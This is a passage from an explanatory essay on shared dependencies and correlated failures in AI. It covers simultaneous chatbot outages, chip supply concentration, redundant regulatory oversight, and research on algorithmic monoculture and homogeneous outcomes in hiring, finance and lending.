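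However, OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can disrupt ChatGPT on its own. On 14 July, an internal change sent too much web traffic to too few servers and caused about 40 minutes of trouble, according to OpenAI (2026). Both explanations could be true, because a routing error does more damage when traffic is heavy. Anyone testing the theory could check OpenAI's published write-up of the September incident to see whether traffic rose before the error began.

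### How unlikely was the overlap?

The outages may also have coincided by chance. If each service were down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year on average. Even by the shorter count, the overlap on 3 September lasted longer than the total expected in 60 years.

This seems to rule out coincidence, but the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. The 1 per cent downtime is only an illustration, and if each service is down 2 per cent of the time, the expected overlap is eight times as long. Outages have also become more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a summary of data from the outage tracker Downdetector, reports 6 days of high disruption to AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

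Shared peak hours matter even more. The outages all began on a weekday morning in the United States, when many people are at work. If all of a service's downtime fell in the busiest quarter of the week, a service down 1 per cent of the time overall would be down 4 per cent of the time in those hours, and the expected overlap would be 16 times as long. With both changes, the expected overlap is about 67 minutes a year, even if no service affects another and they share no equipment. Busy hours make outages overlap more often, just as hard inputs make programs fail together more often in Eckhardt and Lee's result.

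People also picked out this event after it happened. Six services can form 20 different groups of three, and overlapping outages in any of those groups might have made the news. *AI meltdown* (Tech Newsday, 2024) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, went down together in June 2024. *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (Moorhouse, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Claude did so on 20 April 2026.

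The overlap therefore suggests some dependence between the services, but it doesn't show whether the link was a shared building, a surge of users or a busy morning. On the evidence so far, the problem in Memphis probably caused Grok's failure and at least some of Claude's trouble. ChatGPT probably had a separate fault, perhaps made worse by users switching from the other two.

An operator can prepare without knowing the answer. It can ask each vendor which sites and network providers it uses, and whether the vendor could run without any one of them. Ticong also recommends a drill in which a company temporarily removes its main model from a workflow and sees whether staff can finish the same task with the fallback, without requesting new access or rebuilding their prompts. The drill doesn't test whether the fallback can handle the extra load when other companies' users switch to it during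 an outage. Reserved capacity or a smaller model on the company's own machines would help.

Using two products from one vendor is a poor substitute for using two vendors, because both products can depend on the same internal service. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted an OpenAI service that handles logins and other functions, and OpenAI reported errors in ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. A company that used the developer interface as its backup for ChatGPT would have had errors in both.

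### Chip factories fail slowly

AI depends on even fewer companies for its chips than for its models. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 uses three kinds of Nvidia chip, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes all three. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chip-making revenue at about 70 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024, according to its annual report.

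If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories tonight, ChatGPT would still work tomorrow, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. The first effect would be a shortage of new chips, and data centres would then lose capacity gradually as old ones wore out. Users might notice sooner if demand kept growing, because services would have to ration their computing capacity. A stoppage at ASML would take longer still to affect users, since TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already owns.

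Whether TSMC is a single point of failure depends on the outcome at the top of the fault tree. TSMC does not belong in the tree if that outcome is "the service stops today", but it may be a minimal cut set by itself if the outcome is "the service cannot expand next year". A second chip maker would therefore not help a hospital that needs its AI system to work this afternoon, but it might greatly help a government planning ten years of computing supply.

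A flaw in a chip's design is an exception to this slow pace, because it is already inside running machines. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, weaknesses in how processors run instructions ahead of time that could let one program read another's data. Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades. Operators had to patch machines that were otherwise working normally, so an inventory should record each chip's design as well as the factory that made it.

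### Several overseers, or one

Regulators and outside evaluators are backups too, since their job is to catch what a developer has missed. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau attacked the common view that overlapping government agencies are simply wasteful. He applied the engineers' calculation that each additional independent backup makes it much less likely that all of them miss the same hazard. He saw this kind of redundancy in the American constitution, with its separate branches and its federal and state governments.

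Scott Sagan, another political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at nuclear sites might make them less safe, because each guard is another person who could turn out to be a thief or saboteur. Guards may also slack off because they believe a colleague is watching, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Automatic safeguards can also cause harm. During OpenAI's outage of 23 July, services had begun to recover when the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic set off a second wave of disruption.

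A small calculation shows how both can be right. Let p be the chance that an overseer misses a hazard, and q the chance that an overseer causes a disaster, for example by leaking a model's weights. With n independent overseers, the total risk is roughly

pⁿ + nq

The first term, Landau's, shrinks as n grows, while the second, Sagan's, rises. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the risk falls from 0.101 for one overseer to 0.012 for two and 0.004 for three. A fourth raises it slightly, to 0.0041, and a fifth to 0.005. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds as long as each overseer adds some danger of its own. Slacking would increase the risk by raising p as n grows.

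In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared having one international overseer with having several. They found that a central institution would be more efficient and have more political weight, but might be slow and brittle. They concluded that much depends on its design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several oversight bodies can act without each other's permission.

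An AI bill reported in October 2026 raises this choice in the United States. Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Landau's argument counts against a broad override, because a state that had lost the power to regulate a hazard could not step in if federal officials missed it. Supporters of an override can answer that dozens of state rules are costly to follow, and that state regulators who all read the same company reports are less independent than they seem. Both are fair points, but neither justifies stopping a state from acting on a danger that federal officials have overlooked. An override limited to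 duplicate paperwork would give up much less protection than one that covered states' safety powers.

The same draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Because both must agree, neither can make up for the other's failure to recognise a dangerous model. If each body independently misses one dangerous model in ten and wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, requiring both to agree would let through 19 per cent of dangerous models and block 1 per cent of safe ones. Allowing either to act alone would let through 1 per cent of dangerous models and block 19 per cent of safe ones. Accepting more missed dangers to get fewer wrongful bans may be reasonable for a power as drastic as banning a model, but it is wrong for a power to demand information, where a mistake does little harm.

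Several outside organisations may test a new model before release, with different staff and methods, but they all depend on the developer for access. If the developer refuses, allows too little time or supplies a version that differs from the one it releases, every evaluation fails at once. The fault tree has the same structure as that of the bank whose two models ran on one cloud provider.

A second route to the model would remove overseers' shared dependence on the developer for access. A law could give a public body the right to test models whether or not the developer agrees. Researchers can also examine a product themselves, but only after its release and often at the risk of losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. That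 would make the research safer for them, but it would still rely on the developer's promise, so a legal right of access gives more independence.

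## Deciding between one shared model and several

An analyst who knows which models fail together, and why, still has to judge whether the benefits of more variety outweigh the drawbacks. The answer can differ for the firms that use a model, the people they evaluate with it, and everyone else affected by the results.

### Two firms and three candidates

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong, a separate problem from the usual worry that the algorithm will fail everywhere at once. In the paper's model, firms hire from one pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own reviewer or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than any reviewer but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate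 still available.

Suppose two firms choose among three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs in the wrong order, so a smaller q means a more accurate ranking. Let q be 0.5 for each firm's reviewer and 0.46 for the algorithm. A reviewer then ranks the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8 per cent of the time. A firm can expect a hire of the following value:

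| | Other firm uses its reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its reviewer | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 2.236. They would have got 2.241 if neither had adopted it.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. The first firm benefits from the algorithm's accuracy, since its hire is worth 2.472 on average instead of 2.429. The second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 2.000 on average, whereas its own reviewer would have assessed the remaining candidates independently and chosen one worth 2.054.

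This loss is only about 0.25 per cent, and it arises only when the algorithm is slightly better than the reviewers. With these candidates and reviewers, the algorithm's q must be between about 0.450 and 0.468, and the loss stays below half a per cent throughout that range. If q is lower, the algorithm is accurate enough for both firms to gain by sharing it. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its own reviewer if q is higher.

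Whether sharing an algorithm causes a loss also depends on how rankings go wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model, whatever the candidates are worth, there is some level of algorithmic accuracy at which sharing causes a loss. Under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. The losses they calculated were mostly small. With three firms, the value per firm fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another example it fell by about 4 per cent, but the candidates' values there averaged zero, which makes any loss a larger share of the total.

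Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing selfishly always get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. Their proof considers the candidates firms would hire under that arrangement. If firms hiring earlier have already taken candidates worth at least half of that value, the firms together already have that half. Otherwise, at least half is still available, and some firm would gain by changing its source of advice unless the firms were already doing that well.

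They describe the result as reassuring, but it still permits a loss of half. It also holds only if no candidate has negative value and each source of advice is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. An algorithm that consistently ranks strong candidates from one group below weaker ones violates the second condition, and without that condition the loss has no upper limit. An employer with no sign of such a bias has little reason to give up a clearly more accurate algorithm for the sake of variety.

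### People whom every system fails

An applicant may have a stronger reason to want variety. Someone whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, but this is no help if every bank makes the same mistake. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this outcome homogenization: the same people receive the bad outcome from every decision-maker more often than chance predicts. They measured it as

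share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

The ratio divides the observed rate of shared errors by the rate expected if the errors were independent. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants, and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of applicants should be wrongly rejected by both. If the observed share is 4 per cent, the ratio is 4.

The ratio can mislead if it is given without the share of people the models fail. Two copies of a model that fails 10 per cent of people have a ratio of 10, while two copies of one that fails 1 per cent have a ratio of 100, even though the second pair fails a tenth as many people.

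Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components are more likely to fail the same people. Using US census records, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict income and a third to predict health insurance. In one version all three models learned from the same people's records, and in the other from the records of different people in the same population. Average error rates were nearly identical, but across the datasets they tried, sharing records generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong. The effect almost vanished when they compared racial groups instead of individuals, so an audit by race alone would have missed it.

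Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one photo collection, and that CLIP's broader training helped the models built on it avoid those quirks. For both images and text, though, adding only a new final layer to the foundation model made failures more alike than retraining all of it did. A firm that retrains all of a shared model may therefore make its failures somewhat less like those of the model's other users.

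*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial systems, three for each of three tasks, which were recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. On all eleven datasets, the three systems for a task failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one set of spoken digits, all three failed on 12.9 per cent of recordings, about five times the rate expected under independence. On a set of spoken commands, all three failed on only 1 per cent, but that was roughly 260 times the expected rate.

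Some of this overlap probably comes from hard cases or wrong labels, especially for facial emotions, where people can disagree about the right answer. The results on improvement are harder to explain this way. Cases that both other systems also got wrong made up 27 per cent of a system's errors, but only 10 per cent of the errors it later corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, one Amazon system corrected 303 of its errors on a set of reviews, and at least one rival had already got each of those reviews right. Waiting for better models may therefore do little for the people whom every model fails.

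Replacing the models with people would not necessarily reduce shared failures. When Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the doctors' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models'. However, the models' outcomes were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, a disparity the doctors did not show.

### Interviews and jobs

Hiring is the standard example of this harm, partly because a few vendors supply much of the screening software. Bommasani and colleagues noted that one of them, HireVue, had 700 client companies in 2021, including more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 100.

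Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job. Each firm ranked real CVs with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its quarter at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and left 75 per cent of applicants without an interview. Using different models removed most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused. The 0.3 per cent isn't a sensible target, because firms that pick at random will interview some applicants who don't suit the job.

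*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) is more favourable to sharing because it counts jobs instead of interviews. In its model the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. An applicant who scores well on a shared algorithm gets offers from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice, and applicants do better on average than under separate evaluations.

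But a shared algorithm changes which applicants are left unhired. When many firms evaluate applicants separately, a strong applicant needs only one firm to score them highly, and one almost certainly will. Provided extreme scoring errors are rare, the firms together hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm's scores are inaccurate. Under a shared algorithm, one mistakenly low score shuts a strong applicant out of every firm, and a weaker applicant is hired instead.

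Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern when they gave each simulated firm one job to fill. Applicants were most likely to get a firm they preferred when every firm used the same model. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The simulated firms did best with the latest models. These made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their accuracy mattered more to the firms' results than variety did.

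Much of this depends on there being a fixed number of places. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another, so a second system with different blind spots can reduce the number of people whom every system fails. Diversity is therefore worth more in medicine or speech recognition than in a contest for a set number of jobs. Peng and Garg's model of hiring also covers only a single round, but an algorithm that gives the same person a low score every year could keep them out of work for a long time. Peng and Garg did not consider whether sharing an algorithm spreads racial or social bias.

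### Warnings and events in finance

In financial markets, similar decisions also harm people who had no part in them. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one unit. If they decide independently, the typical gap between purchases and sales is about 10 units. If every two traders' decisions have a correlation of 0.1, the gap is about 33, and if all the traders do the same thing, it is 100. A large gap moves prices for everyone, but no single trader has much reason to pay for a different model to prevent it.

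Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, brought this concern to regulators' attention before Gensler became head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They concluded that deep learning was "likely to increase systemic risks", as quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). An opinion article, Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, replied that fund managers make so many different design choices that a monoculture is unlikely. But language models with different designs often give the same wrong answers, so varied design choices don't rule one out. The question can only be settled by comparing the trades that differently designed models make.

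The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that traders using similar models or data could take increasingly correlated positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many banks to misprice the same risks. The report described both as possibilities, and added that AI might reduce the danger by improving risk management or letting fund managers tailor portfolios to each client. It said autonomous trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production".

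The report did point to two real events. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many institutions mispriced the same risks, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services. These events are good evidence that shared judgements and shared suppliers can hurt many firms at once, but neither shows AI making traders act alike.

In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was testing for herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents responding identically to one signal could cause a "market meltdown", as reported in The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). An experiment published by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, gives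 some reason to doubt that agents would respond identically. AI agents decided whether to withdraw money from a simulated fund, and the language models formed differing beliefs, which made them less coordinated but also less predictable.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has warned about a different source of correlated losses. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) listed the sustainability of AI investment among the main pressures on the world economy, and its *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* said that borrowing was playing a growing part in financing that investment. Investors who all own AI companies' shares and debt could lose money together even if people made every trade.

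Axios suggested making financial institutions hold more capital, which would help them absorb losses from any cause. The regulator would not have to work out which models were alike. But capital is expensive to hold in calm years, and holding more of it doesn't make trades less similar.

### What more vendors would change

Competition authorities could try to create variety by blocking mergers between AI developers or stopping cloud companies from favouring their own models. Geer and colleagues similarly argued for limiting Windows' share of critical industries. But there are strong forces towards concentration, and the Bank of England named the cost of building large models and companies owning several stages of production, though it expected freely available models to work against concentration.

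Having more suppliers would help most with outages, price rises and product withdrawals, because customers can respond to all of these by switching. However, the Bank doubted that firms could always switch quickly. Interoperability rules could help by requiring suppliers to let customers move their data and tools to a rival. Such rules would probably cost less than breaking up a company, and would make an existing second supplier more useful. But suppliers would then share a common interface, and a flaw in it could affect all of them at once.

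Competition between AI companies is a much less reliable remedy for shared errors than using different models. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms using various models from one company excluded only slightly more applicants than firms drawing on models from every company, so most of the benefit came from using different models, whoever made them. Rivals can also share equipment, as Anthropic and SpaceXAI do in Memphis. An authority reviewing a merger could test how much the companies' errors overlap by giving both companies' models the same cases and counting the people whom only one model serves correctly. Those people would lose out if the merged company dropped the model that serves them correctly.

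Regulators can also supervise a shared supplier instead of trying to bring in more suppliers. A 2023 British law lets financial regulators set rules for outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England said AI suppliers might eventually come under it. Supervision preserves the savings from sharing a supplier, but everyone then depends on the supervisor to notice any flaw in the shared model.

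### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers could also try to make models fail on different people. If lenders each trained a model on independent data, they would be less likely to all misjudge the same applicant than if they shared one model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how close lenders could come to this with only one dataset between them.

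They found that it depends on where the mistake comes from. Training involves random choices, such as a model's starting values, and some mistakes come from those. Retraining on the same data with fresh random choices can then help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods whose prediction about a person rarely changes with the data sample, as long as the random choices stay the same. If q is the chance that one model misjudges the person, and ρ limits how often a new sample changes the prediction, the chance that k models all misjudge them is at most

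(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds when q is below one half, for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples. With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit for at least nine samples in ten is 9 per cent with two models and about 0.24 per cent with five.

Retraining can't help if the data contain nobody like the applicant. Suppose one borrower in a thousand belongs to a group that is creditworthy for unusual reasons. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records, and to 0.1 per cent about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

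A simpler approach is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. Cohen and colleagues generally preferred this, because methods with the stability their proof requires need far more data. But a model trained on half the records will usually make more mistakes. Each lender would be accepting a somewhat worse model so that fewer people were rejected by every lender, and it has little reason to do that unless a regulator or a common supplier arranges it.

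Splitting also leaves any shared foundation model in place. Suppose a foundation model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Lenders' models built on a sound one never misjudge a certain applicant, and those built on a flawed one do so 20 per cent of the time, so the average error rate is 10 per cent. Two lenders with separate foundation models would both be wrong 1 per cent of the time, but two sharing one would both be wrong 2 per cent of the time, even if they adapted it using separate data. These results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions, so they don't show how much a deployed language model would gain.

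A firm that buys a finished model has no control over its training, but it can offer rejected applicants a review by a different method, such as a person who hasn't seen the model's score. This takes staff time, so it makes sense to start with the people whom every firm has rejected. No single employer or bank knows who they are, but a vendor that screens for many firms could find out by linking its records. Applicants might reasonably object to a company keeping a list of everyone who had been rejected everywhere.
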